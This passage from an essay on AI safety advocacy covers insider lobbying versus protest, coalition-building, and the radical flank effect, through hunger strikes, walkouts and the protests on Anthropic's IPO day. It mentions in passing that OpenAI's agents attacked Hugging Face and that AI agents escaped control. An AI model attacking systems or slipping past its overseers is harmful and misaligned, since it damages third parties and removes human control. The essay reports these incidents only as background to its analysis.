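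A commenter named Tom, who works closely with people in French AI policy, doubted that CeSIA had contributed much to the larger outcomes Charbel had listed. Charbel agreed that attribution was difficult and said CeSIA had been absent from most of the relevant meetings. Tom's other criticism is harder to answer. Outsiders don't see private advice, so nobody corrects it when it is bad, and one clumsy organisation can lose the trust of the three or four officials who matter. An adviser who wants to keep that trust also has a reason to avoid raising anything unwelcome. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI adds that when an official document adopts an insider's wording, the wording was probably already acceptable, perhaps because of public debate.

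Advocates can also lose their access to policymakers after an election, as Charbel acknowledges. The British AI Security Institute survived a change of government, but Biden's executive order did not. Charbel has found the United States to be the main obstacle in several international forums, and he concedes that if it refuses to engage until 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait. Public support takes longer to build but doesn't depend on a particular minister staying in office.

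Quiet work matters most after a law has passed. The European Union's AI Act will have little effect unless the European Commission's AI Office applies it and the responsible commissioner is willing to fine large American companies during a geopolitical crisis. Few voters will follow those decisions, so Culpepper would expect business to do well on them. A large incident can change that. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, authorities did not have to wait for Congress to pass an AI law. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic examined hacking incidents and the loss of control over models.

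### What set off the wave of autumn 2026

PauseAI's recruitment figures, reported in Formosa Deportiva, suggest that news events drew in more volunteers than the group's own protests did. New volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. In the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning, 681 signed up. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so its own work contributed something, but none of its earlier protests had come close to having this effect. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London who joined a different group, Pull The Plug, gave the attack and the resignation as her reasons.

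Shor's data suggest the same thing. That autumn, he reported that AI's salience had risen as much in a single week as in the whole previous year. That year included marches, extensive political advertising, and the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. If Shor is right, these efforts and all the other AI-related events of that year together raised AI's salience about as much as one week of alarming news.

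The book had more effect on politicians. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the House progressive caucus, read it and became convinced of the danger, and the attack and the resignation later gave him an occasion to act. Soares used to struggle to get legislators' attention, but when he went to Washington to meet one representative after Coxon's resignation, about six others came in to ask how much time was left and what they should do. According to a sympathetic observer who posts as Tenobrus, senators from both parties at a hearing on rogue AI agents knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and wanted both stricter liability and new laws. One asked whether Congress should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal.

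Incidents and defectors therefore explain when the wave came and most of its size. Earlier campaigning helps explain why alarmed people had groups to join and why representatives could question someone who had spent years on the subject. Defection and campaigning also overlapped, since Coxon turned his resignation into a public appeal. Opposition to data centres grew independently. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity known for defending green-belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in the country.

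Charbel only partly accepts the argument that if events cause most of the alarm, advocates may be more useful telling officials how to respond. When Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking, the officials he deals with began to take cyberattacks seriously, but they did not become more worried about biological weapons or losing control of AI. Someone still has to explain the dangers that an incident doesn't demonstrate.

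## Whether to campaign on extinction risk alone or with other AI concerns

People who dislike AI usually worry first about jobs, children talking to chatbots, surveillance, or a data centre planned near their home, and few start with the fear that AI could kill everyone. Safety advocates can campaign on extinction risk alone and accept a smaller following, or they can join these more popular causes and risk losing control of the campaign's demands.

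### Where extinction ranks among people's worries

In a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to Transformer. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 found 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Seismic also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Few women work in AI safety, especially in technical jobs, so the people most worried about AI have usually not been the ones campaigning.

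People can take existential risk seriously and still rank it low because they worry more about losing their jobs next year. By October 2026, nearly two-thirds of the voters in Shor's polling thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Seismic's poll also came before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so existential risk may since have moved up the list.

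In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to see news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants still worried much more about the present harms.

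Groups that campaign on jobs or bias seem to lose little when their allies mention extinction, which is reassuring for a coalition. But the experiments measured what people said after seeing headlines, not whether they would vote or march. They also did not track whether people who joined a campaign over a data centre later came to care about extinction. A broad campaign depends on at least some of its members doing so.

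### A demand that has to keep changing

Leicht made the fullest case against a broad campaign in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. He thought arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to sustain a popular movement, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology in general, and find simple claims they could all accept.

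Leicht argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge its success by whether that demand is met. Replacing the demand can feel like betrayal and split the movement. Yet the most useful AI policies depend on facts that change quickly, such as how competitive Chinese models are and how companies divide their computing power between training and running models. In his view, a movement founded on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, would already have an unworkable demand. The campaign for Brexit united people with very different grievances because they all wanted one thing. Leicht saw nothing comparable in AI safety. Its advocates were asking for transparency and whistleblower protection, and he doubted that such requests could rouse a movement.

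*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) draws lessons from the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement held a broad coalition together with a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Neither government adopted the freeze, so the precedent is stronger evidence against Leicht's worry about splits than it is evidence that such a demand can win.

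AI campaigners now have a demand of similar size. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Because the definition concerns what a system can do, it should last longer than a limit on computing power. The regulator would have to work out how to test for those abilities, but it could revise its tests without campaigners having to change their demand. Culpepper's research suggests, though, that business would have the most influence over those revisions.

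### Progress that nobody can see

Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so if a seat-belt law prevents too few, they can move on to car design or speed limits and explain why. Leicht points out that AI safety has no such measure, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling. Some apparent victories may even be harmful, for example if a company withholds an advanced model from the public but keeps using it internally.

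John Sherman told Transformer that advocates need to persuade people "that they can make a difference" more than that superintelligence is bad. Allied causes help with this because their victories, such as a cancelled data centre or a new child-safety law, are easy to see. But these victories are not a good measure of progress on catastrophic risk, and a movement that judges itself mainly by them has begun to change its goal.

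Incidents in which AI systems escape control might be a better measure. Shortly before a San Francisco march on 17 September, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Campaigners could track such cases as road-safety groups track crashes. But the count would depend on what companies detect and choose to publish, so it could fall just because they looked less carefully.

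### Capture by more popular causes

Leicht worried most that other causes would take over the movement. Resentment of large corporations, environmental concern and fear of discrimination all attract more people than existential risk does, and he expected the 2028 presidential election to make populism more appealing. If safety advocates couldn't tell members clearly what to do, people with simpler answers would. Legislators could then satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with a law that did nothing about catastrophe.

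Alex McCoy, who led left-wing coalition-building at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that staying out makes this outcome more likely. He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money and political influence by argument alone, so they need powerful allies. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, because people feel those problems now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Sherman also recommends taking "side roads" to existential risk, and says that advocates who refuse to are making no progress.

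McCoy calls these grievances symptoms of one disease, a small group of unaccountable billionaires seeking enormous power. This gives the allies a common opponent, but they may want different remedies. Public ownership or a share of the profits could solve the problem of who controls AI, but if nobody can control superintelligence, a publicly owned company could cause the same catastrophe as a private one.

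Allied groups have been most useful where they already had a reason to defend the same laws as safety advocates. Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* describes a letter against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for three years. The signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Biological Diversity. The organiser's spokesman talked about chatbots that had pushed minors towards suicide, pornographic deepfakes, and automated decisions about health and jobs. He did not mention extinction, but a ban on state regulation could also have weakened laws on catastrophic risk such as California's SB 53. This supports McCoy's claim that allies add power. The letter doesn't show whether they would use that power to limit frontier training, but at least one signatory, Public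 Citizen, backed the walkout for an AI freeze in October 2026.

A broader alliance can also draw more people to protests. In early 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. But Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and an assembly might decide that development should continue. One musician at the march proposed licences for legitimate uses of AI, which would do little to stop a company from building a dangerous system.

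The San Francisco march of July 2026 suggests a way to limit capture. About 400 people attended, and they complained of rising rents, job cuts and environmental damage as well as existential risk, but the organisers made only one demand, the conditional pause (Financial Express, *Stop AI Race*, 2026). A campaign can include people with different concerns without turning each concern into a demand, as long as someone has the authority to keep the list short. A single organisation can do this more easily than a coalition whose members all expect something in return.

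### Sponsored activism and real support

Leicht also fears that campaigners could damage the public support they already have. He thinks the 99 to 1 Senate vote in 2025 was possible because senators believed that opposition to the moratorium was genuine. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn had voiced that opposition on the right. If safety funders had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a sponsored campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. The campaigners Leicht has spoken to reply that votes count regardless of who inspired them. He answers that legislators care less about 5,000 activists than about the millions of voters whose mood those activists seem to reveal, and that activists recruited by a foundation reveal much less about that mood.

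Opponents soon made this charge. Protos, an outlet hostile to the campaign, attacked Irreplaceable, the organiser of the Freeze AI walkout, in *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. It reported that the group was offering organisers $2,000 a week, had not disclosed its donors, and shared a strategist, Jeremy Ornstein, with the Center for AI Safety. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, made similar accusations against Humans First, whose original incorporators had worked at the Center for AI Safety. The Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

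Paying organisers doesn't prove that the anger is artificial, since trade unions and churches do it too, and polls had found widespread unease about AI long before Irreplaceable existed. Keeping donors secret is harder to defend, because it lets opponents attack the source of the money without answering the argument. Publishing the donors' names would do little harm compared with the suspicion it might remove. Nobody has measured whether legislators have discounted public opinion because of these stories. Support for government action remained high among Republicans and Democrats in October, after both articles had appeared.

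### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht would replace the single movement with many small organisations, each representing people with a particular interest in AI. His model is Encode, a youth group that has made progress on legislation against AI-generated sexual images of children. Others could represent workers or artists. Such groups are harder to capture because their members want something specific. If one embarrasses itself, the damage is less likely to spread to safety researchers, since the public doesn't think of it as a safety group.

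Leicht and McCoy both want people with their own grievances to supply the political force, and they disagree mainly about whether to unite them in one coalition. Leicht's approach avoids fights over a common platform, but it doesn't settle who would ask for limits on superintelligence. An artists' group that wins payment for training data has no further reason to campaign. Encode offers a partial answer, because it also co-sponsored SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk. A narrow group can take up the larger issue if its leaders care about it, and they may find that easier after winning something for their own members.

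### The walkout of 20 October 2026

The Freeze AI walkout tried the broad approach on a national scale. Irreplaceable was less than two months old at the time. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The list of partners grew from 18 to 22 organisations before the walkout. They included the environmental groups Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Campus Climate Network, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Schools Drop ICE, whose name refers to the federal immigration police. Only a few, such as Stop the AI Race and Evitable, work mainly on AI. None was a prominent conservative organisation.

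The walkout's slogan was "Freeze AI Now", but a freeze needs a scope and a condition for ending it. According to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, the organisers want to pause new AI development until the public has more say in how people use AI, a share in its economic benefits, and stronger safety protections. These conditions match Irreplaceable's permanent programme of "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". The group's home page defines the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks.

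Local participants often asked for something else. At Florida A&M University, students concentrated on surveillance. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that an organiser of a rally outside the state's utilities regulator in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. In Boston, the organisers called for a freeze until safety and oversight were stronger, but the president of the state teachers' union summed up his members' demands as "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). Leicht predicted this drift, although Irreplaceable's national demand did not change.

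Turnout was modest where reporters counted it. Irreplaceable had hoped for walkouts at more than 100 colleges, but activists rallied at about 50 cities and campuses. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI. Dozens protested at the State University of New York at Purchase, many of them worried about entry-level jobs or about classmates who could no longer write an essay, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If all 50 sites had drawn 50 people each, about twice the number outside OpenAI, the total would have been 2,500. In its appeal, Irreplaceable had recalled the million people who filled Central Park for the nuclear freeze in 1982. The campaign had a long list of partners, but evidently that didn't mean they had brought their members. The July march, with one organiser and one demand, had drawn many times more people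 in San Francisco.

The demand's effect on catastrophic risk would depend on which version became law. A federal freeze on training more capable models would remove the most direct source of the danger in the United States for as long as it lasted, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Public consultation and a share of the profits could satisfy two of the three conditions for lifting the freeze without making any system easier to control. Denver's version would do much less, because a company could train its models in another state. Limits on data centres might slow the growth of computing power, but only if enough places adopted them.

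The timetable is another difficulty. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for politicians to endorse the group's programme during the 2028 campaign, for federal legislation to pass in 2029, and for binding rules to be in force by 1 January 2030. If Kokotajlo is right to expect an intelligence explosion in 2027, those rules would come about two years too late. They would be in time on many other forecasts, and a movement that starts early may be able to act faster after an incident. The 2028 endorsements will also be a test for capture, because a candidate might promise a say and a stake without committing to the slowdown, and Irreplaceable would have to decide whether to support her anyway.

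Its next step focused more on catastrophic risk than the walkout did. In November its education fund, Public Citizen and two other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company from developing and releasing new models. They argued that knowingly creating such dangers was a public nuisance. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the complaint relied on incidents in which AI agents had escaped control and on company staff's own warnings about human extinction. One of the plaintiffs, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, based its argument on harm that chatbots had already done to children, but asked for the same remedy. So far, other causes have displaced existential risk at many local events but not in Irreplaceable's national campaign.

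### The creators' campaign

On 3 October the Center for AI Safety helped launch a narrower appeal called Team Human. Online video creators including Kyle Hill, Lindsay Nikole and Species asked their audiences to sign a two-sentence statement. It warned that AI was moving faster than people's ability to control it, and called for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It did not mention jobs, children or data centres.

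This demand addresses catastrophic risk more directly than the other. It covers other countries as well as the United States, and a dividend or a rule about classrooms would not satisfy it. It is also easy to keep unchanged, because every signatory has agreed to the same words. But it doesn't specify how much to slow down, who would check, or what would happen to a country that refused, so governments could claim to have met it with a weak agreement.

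The creators had more than 300 million subscribers combined. That figure counts people once for each channel they follow, and many subscribers would not have seen the videos. Signing also takes far less commitment than walking out of class or work. The Center plans to deliver the signatures to legislators, who will want to know how many signatories live in their districts and whether those people would change their vote. A nurses' union can answer such questions about its members more easily than a video creator can answer them about viewers.

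Some of the Center's work addressed concerns other than extinction. It co-ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes, which invited songs about falling in love with a chatbot or watching a machine learn your job. The winner was a folk song about what people lose, creatively and environmentally, when machines make art. The songs could draw on any worry about AI while the statement contained only one request, a division similar to the one at the July march.

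### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

A coalition can also lose support by becoming identified with one party. Because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto, a demand that appeals only to Democrats can't become law before 2029. Irreplaceable accepts this delay, since it plans to wait for a new president. But its partners come mostly from progressive causes, which may make Republican support harder to win afterwards too.

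By autumn 2026, voters had not divided much by party on the policy itself. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill in September. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* puts support at 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. A nine-point gap is small for a bill by two well-known progressives. The gap was much wider in Pew's poll on how much AI mattered to people's votes, and it mattered more to supporters of Democratic candidates. Republicans may therefore agree with the policy but press their representatives less to pass it. One poll on each question can't show whether either gap is growing.

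Party leaders had moved further apart than their voters. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", while Sanders and Casar wanted their bill to be a priority for a Democratic Congress. Voters who haven't thought much about an issue often take their view from politicians they trust, so this could eventually divide the public as well. The Data for Progress poll came before Trump's speech, but Shor still found large majorities in both parties for government action in October, which suggests the speech had not had much effect by then.

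Some advocates have tried to prevent a split by building alliances that include both sides. Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the American Federation of Teachers and a congress of Christian leaders backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute helped to coordinate. PauseAI and ControlAI signed it alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Such broad support required a list of 34 principles, which ranged from labels on AI-generated content to criminal liability for executives, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. The Future of Life Institute also spent $8 million on advertisements in five states, including Kentucky and Maine. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported that Sanders, Blackburn and Bannon were all on the programme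 at the institute's assembly in Washington in September.

Humans First took the opposite course. According to The Dossier, it stopped trying to build a bipartisan coalition in spring 2026 to concentrate on conservative activists, with the Republican organiser Amy Kremer as its chair. Its progressive staff were to form a separate organisation. There is a practical case for the split, because a conservative is more likely to listen to Kremer than to a left-wing organiser, though the newsletter presented it as proof of deception. The two organisations could still ask for the same law, but they would have to coordinate, and each would face pressure from its own side to add demands that the other could not accept.

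## How protest affects moderates and company staff

A movement can have some members protest against a company while others advise it, but the protests will also affect the advisers. Alexander feared that attacks on the industry would make AI researchers hostile to everyone who worries about safety. Other advocates hope that angry protests will make the advisers' job easier. Social scientists have tested both ideas in the civil rights, animal rights and climate movements. But they mostly studied donors and the public, and AI safety advocates also need to know how protest affects staff at the companies it targets.

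### How confrontation could help or hurt insiders

Protesters sitting in front of a frontier company's doors may help an outside evaluator who is negotiating for access to its unreleased models. Someone who wants to read the company's test results looks reasonable next to people who want it shut down. Executives may sign an agreement with her to show journalists that they take safety seriously. Some of the reporters who came to cover the arrests may also ask what the models can do, and her findings will then reach more people.

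The protest may also make her work harder. Executives who see all their critics as one group may suspect that protesters will publicize whatever she learns, and may limit what she can see. Employees who see a sign calling them reckless may feel loyal to their colleagues and stop sharing doubts they would have mentioned a week earlier. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 had already given staff a reason to be careful about talking to outsiders.

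In the earlier inequality, these reactions are part of e, the damage a campaign does if no slowdown follows. If the protesters help the evaluator more than they hurt her, they reduce e and may make it negative.

### Donors to the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of radical flank effects in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), which examined how much money seven American civil rights organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. He found that outside income rose for moderate organisations such as the National Urban League, especially in the later 1960s, as foundations, companies and government funded groups they found acceptable. This ran counter to a common view that riots and talk of Black Power had turned white supporters against the whole movement. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which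 had become more radical, lost much of its support.

Haines measured what wealthy and powerful outsiders did, which is better evidence than survey answers. But he studied only seven organisations over 14 years, and had no similar movement without a radical wing for comparison. New civil rights laws, the murder of Martin Luther King and the growth of large foundations could all have increased donations.

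More money for moderates also doesn't mean their demands were met. Some donors may have hoped that a well-funded moderate group would calm things down. An AI company could react to protest similarly by paying for more safety research while still training its next model on schedule. The moderates would have gained from the protest, but the risk from AI might be no lower.

### Experiments on radical tactics and radical aims

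*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, meaning action that harms others or causes serious disruption. Some participants learned about moderate protests and others about more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The protesters included animal rights activists, opponents of abortion and opponents of Trump. Extreme action reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its cause in five. Participants thought the action immoral and felt less in common with the people who took it. The researchers called this a dilemma because the actions that attract attention and put pressure on institutions often lose popular support.

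*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Willer, Feinberg and Brent Simpson, seems at first to contradict the earlier paper. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change, everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the description of another group in the same movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants thought the moderates were less radical, and identified with and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

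The two papers measured support for different things. A blockade can reduce support for the whole movement and for the people who carry it out, and still make the moderates more popular. The moderates gain only if the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments could easily do this because the researchers had described each group to them. Someone half-listening to a news report about AI would have to distinguish PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race, which have very similar names but different rules and demands.

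These experiments also offer little support for some advocates' hope that demanding a total ban will make a pause look moderate, because a more radical demand did not by itself help the moderate group. But the participants read only one short description, and a demand that politicians and journalists repeat for years may have an effect that such an experiment can't detect.

### Surveys around British climate protests

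In April 2022, Social Change Lab commissioned a survey of about 2,000 British adults before, during and after a campaign in which the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked oil terminals. Support for climate policies did not fall. The share of people who said they were likely to take part in climate action rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, though many people who say they will join a campaign never do.

For a second survey, pollsters questioned the same 1,415 people before and after a week of protests in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil activists climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and colleagues published the results in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that had not taken part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.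 People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

A rise of 2.6 percentage points is small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests. A United Nations climate summit was also in the news that week and may have contributed to the rise. But the result agrees with the 2022 experiments, and it comes from real groups and a protest that annoyed many drivers.

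Social Change Lab says that Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, had a similar effect. Transformer reports that the public disliked the group's tactics and that the group said it had failed. But the lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate organisations won policy changes. Those organisations already had proposals ready, so this case also depended on insiders who could use the attention.

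None of these researchers surveyed employees of an organisation that protesters were targeting. A driver stuck on the M25 has no particular reason to side with an oil company, but an employee of an AI company has colleagues there and probably owns shares in it. When protesters call the company reckless, she may take it as a judgement on herself. She also knows more about the subject than most of the public and may already share the protesters' fears, so she could react more strongly than the public, either for or against the protesters.

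Researchers could study this by asking staff before and after a protest how willing they were to raise concerns with managers, meet advocates or sign a petition. The company's employees in other cities would make a useful comparison group. The evidence on AI companies so far is much weaker, consisting of anecdotes and the order in which events happened.

### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike mostly harms the striker, so it should avoid much of the public disapproval that Feinberg and his colleagues found. It also puts moral pressure on people who walk past the striker every day. When Guido Reichstadter began his strike outside Anthropic on 1 September 2025, he addressed the company's employees as well as its managers and directors. According to Thubron (2025), *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, Reichstadter had a letter delivered to Dario Amodei's desk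 that day, asking Amodei to stop developing frontier AI and do all he could to end the race.

Trazzi began his own strike outside Google DeepMind a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis only for a public promise of a conditional pause. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that Trazzi stopped fasting on the advice of two doctors after he fainted, while Sheremet planned to continue. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. According to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Business Insider, The Verge and other outlets covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

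Four months later, Hassabis came close to giving Trazzi what he had wanted when he said he would be open to a collective pause. The strike may have helped prompt journalists to ask about one. But Hassabis told a Bloomberg journalist only "I think so", according to Financial Express, and his answer did not commit the company to anything.

The strike had a clearer effect on the protest movement than on the companies, which stayed silent. It first brought Trazzi to public attention, and within a year he was leading marches of hundreds of people. But those marches were also outside pressure, so they don't show that hunger strikes help insiders.

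Elliot Callender, the 22-year-old who had argued at Christie's picnic for a complete stop, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Besides an end to RSI, he wanted the company to stop training AI and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026). No executive of a listed company could plausibly agree to that, so the strike had more chance of working through publicity than through negotiation. Callender seemed to agree. He said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go without food for 40 days or more, Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reported, and he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho,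 2026).

Amodei announced the six-week delay to Anthropic's next model on the eighth day of the strike. The prospectus, published before Callender began, had already mentioned a delay, which weakens the case for giving him some of the credit.

### Stop AI's blockades

Reichstadter co-founded Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on AGI. In February 2025 its members sat down in front of OpenAI's doors and demanded that the company close. Police arrested three of them for trespassing, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Police had also arrested Reichstadter for chaining those doors shut.

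Stop AI's office blockades mainly delay the company's own staff, whereas Just Stop Oil's motorway blockades delayed thousands of people who had nothing to do with oil. The public therefore has less reason to be angry at Stop AI, but employees, some of whom advocates hope to win over, have more. The British surveys probably overstate how much public hostility Stop AI provokes, and they don't measure how the company's employees feel.

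Relations worsened in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior Stop AI member allegedly made. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Employees who have been through a lockdown may avoid a peaceful protest outside the same building because they can't be sure who is in the crowd. They may also be reluctant to meet a moderate advocate if they don't know how close she is to the protesters.

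### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The Molotov cocktail attack of April 2026 was much more serious than any blockade. The 2022 experiments are weak grounds for expecting it to make peaceful groups look moderate, because participants read about two clearly separate groups, whereas the arrested suspect had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. Opponents could use that to link the attack to one of the movement's more cautious organisations, which bars its members from breaking the law. PauseAI condemned the attack to try to make the separation clear again, and it had to persuade people who might not have known its rules.

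An attack on an executive's home can also make his employees fear that they are next. Managers can then present any contact with activists as a security risk, and staff who agree with the activists have a good reason to keep quiet. No survey comparable to Social Change Lab's measured how the attack changed opinion among the public or at OpenAI.

Later events suggest that any damage from the attack was limited. Some people who worked in AI joined the San Francisco march in July, many more signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month, and public support for government action was still high in October. The attack may still have reduced support for advocates, but the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation raised concern in the meantime and could have hidden the drop.

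### Anthropic's first day on the stock market

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters and outside the Nasdaq building in New York. In San Francisco the day began with a rally for a ban on RSI. The speakers included Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI. Stop AI members arrived around noon and sat down in front of the entrance. According to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and released them with citations. Reichstadter was one of the four.

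Reports of attendance in San Francisco differ, probably mostly because reporters counted at different times. The Guardian reported about three dozen people at 11:00, when the rally was due to start, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. AFP reported around a hundred in Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported more than 100, with far fewer left by the afternoon, when police made their arrests. Even the highest figure is well below the 400 who marched in July, although the organisers of the November rally had only a couple of days to prepare.

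The New York protest was smaller, at about 30 people, and had a different message. Common Dreams reports that Stop Funding Billionaires, which helped organise it, objected that workers' pension funds would end up holding overpriced AI shares. Other participants complained about immigration enforcement, military uses of AI and the environment. At least four people tried to block the building's front door and were quickly arrested (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*).

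The arrests made headlines on both coasts, so a few people willing to be arrested can get coverage that a crowd of 30 would normally struggle to attract. But this was the largest share sale in history, and reporters were already covering it. The same blockade on an ordinary day might have attracted much less attention.

Investors seemed unconcerned by the rally. Anthropic had sold its shares at $83, and they closed the day at $97.17. Coxon had said it didn't matter whether people invested, because he wanted a ban. For him, the rally's success depended more on legislators and Anthropic's employees, and nobody reported how either group reacted.

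### Whether the protest was too friendly

Two days later, Karthik Tadepalli, who had found the San Francisco rally encouraging, complained in *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026) that it had been too kind to Anthropic. He noticed signs that only insiders would understand, such as "What did METR see?", a reference to the evaluators' report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Another sign referred to Anthropic's promise not to push the frontier. One speaker called out "shut it down!" to cheers, then hurried back to the microphone to explain that this meant only RSI. Tadepalli thought these messages treated Anthropic as an ally that had slipped up rather than a company that had to be stopped. He argued that the public would not believe there was an emergency if the protesters didn't sound as if they faced one.

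He understood why they held back. Many of them knew and liked people at Anthropic, and he quoted one who described the staff as thoughtful, intelligent and careful. He also thought a harsher protest might alienate employees who cared about safety, and wondered whether the organisers had good reasons for speaking gently to staff and more forcefully to regulators.

Tadepalli drew his answer from the 2022 University of California strike, in which tens of thousands of academic workers stopped work over pay and conditions. He had helped to organise the graduate students. Nearly all of those he spoke to wanted to protest against the university, but most liked their own supervisors and feared that a strike would damage the relationship. Without softening their demands, the organisers explained that the dispute was with the university and not with individual professors, and the professors he talked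 to understood. He expects Anthropic's staff to understand too if they already agree that RSI is dangerous.

The comparison works well for the protesters, who can oppose an institution without treating everyone in it as an enemy, but less well for the staff. A professor could support the students' demand for better pay and carry on with her own research, whereas a ban on RSI would stop some of the research that Anthropic's employees do and could reduce the value of their shares. The closest equivalent at the university would have been a strike to close the professors' laboratories. Tadepalli also relied only on his own conversations with professors, and those most offended by the strike may not have wanted to talk to an organiser.

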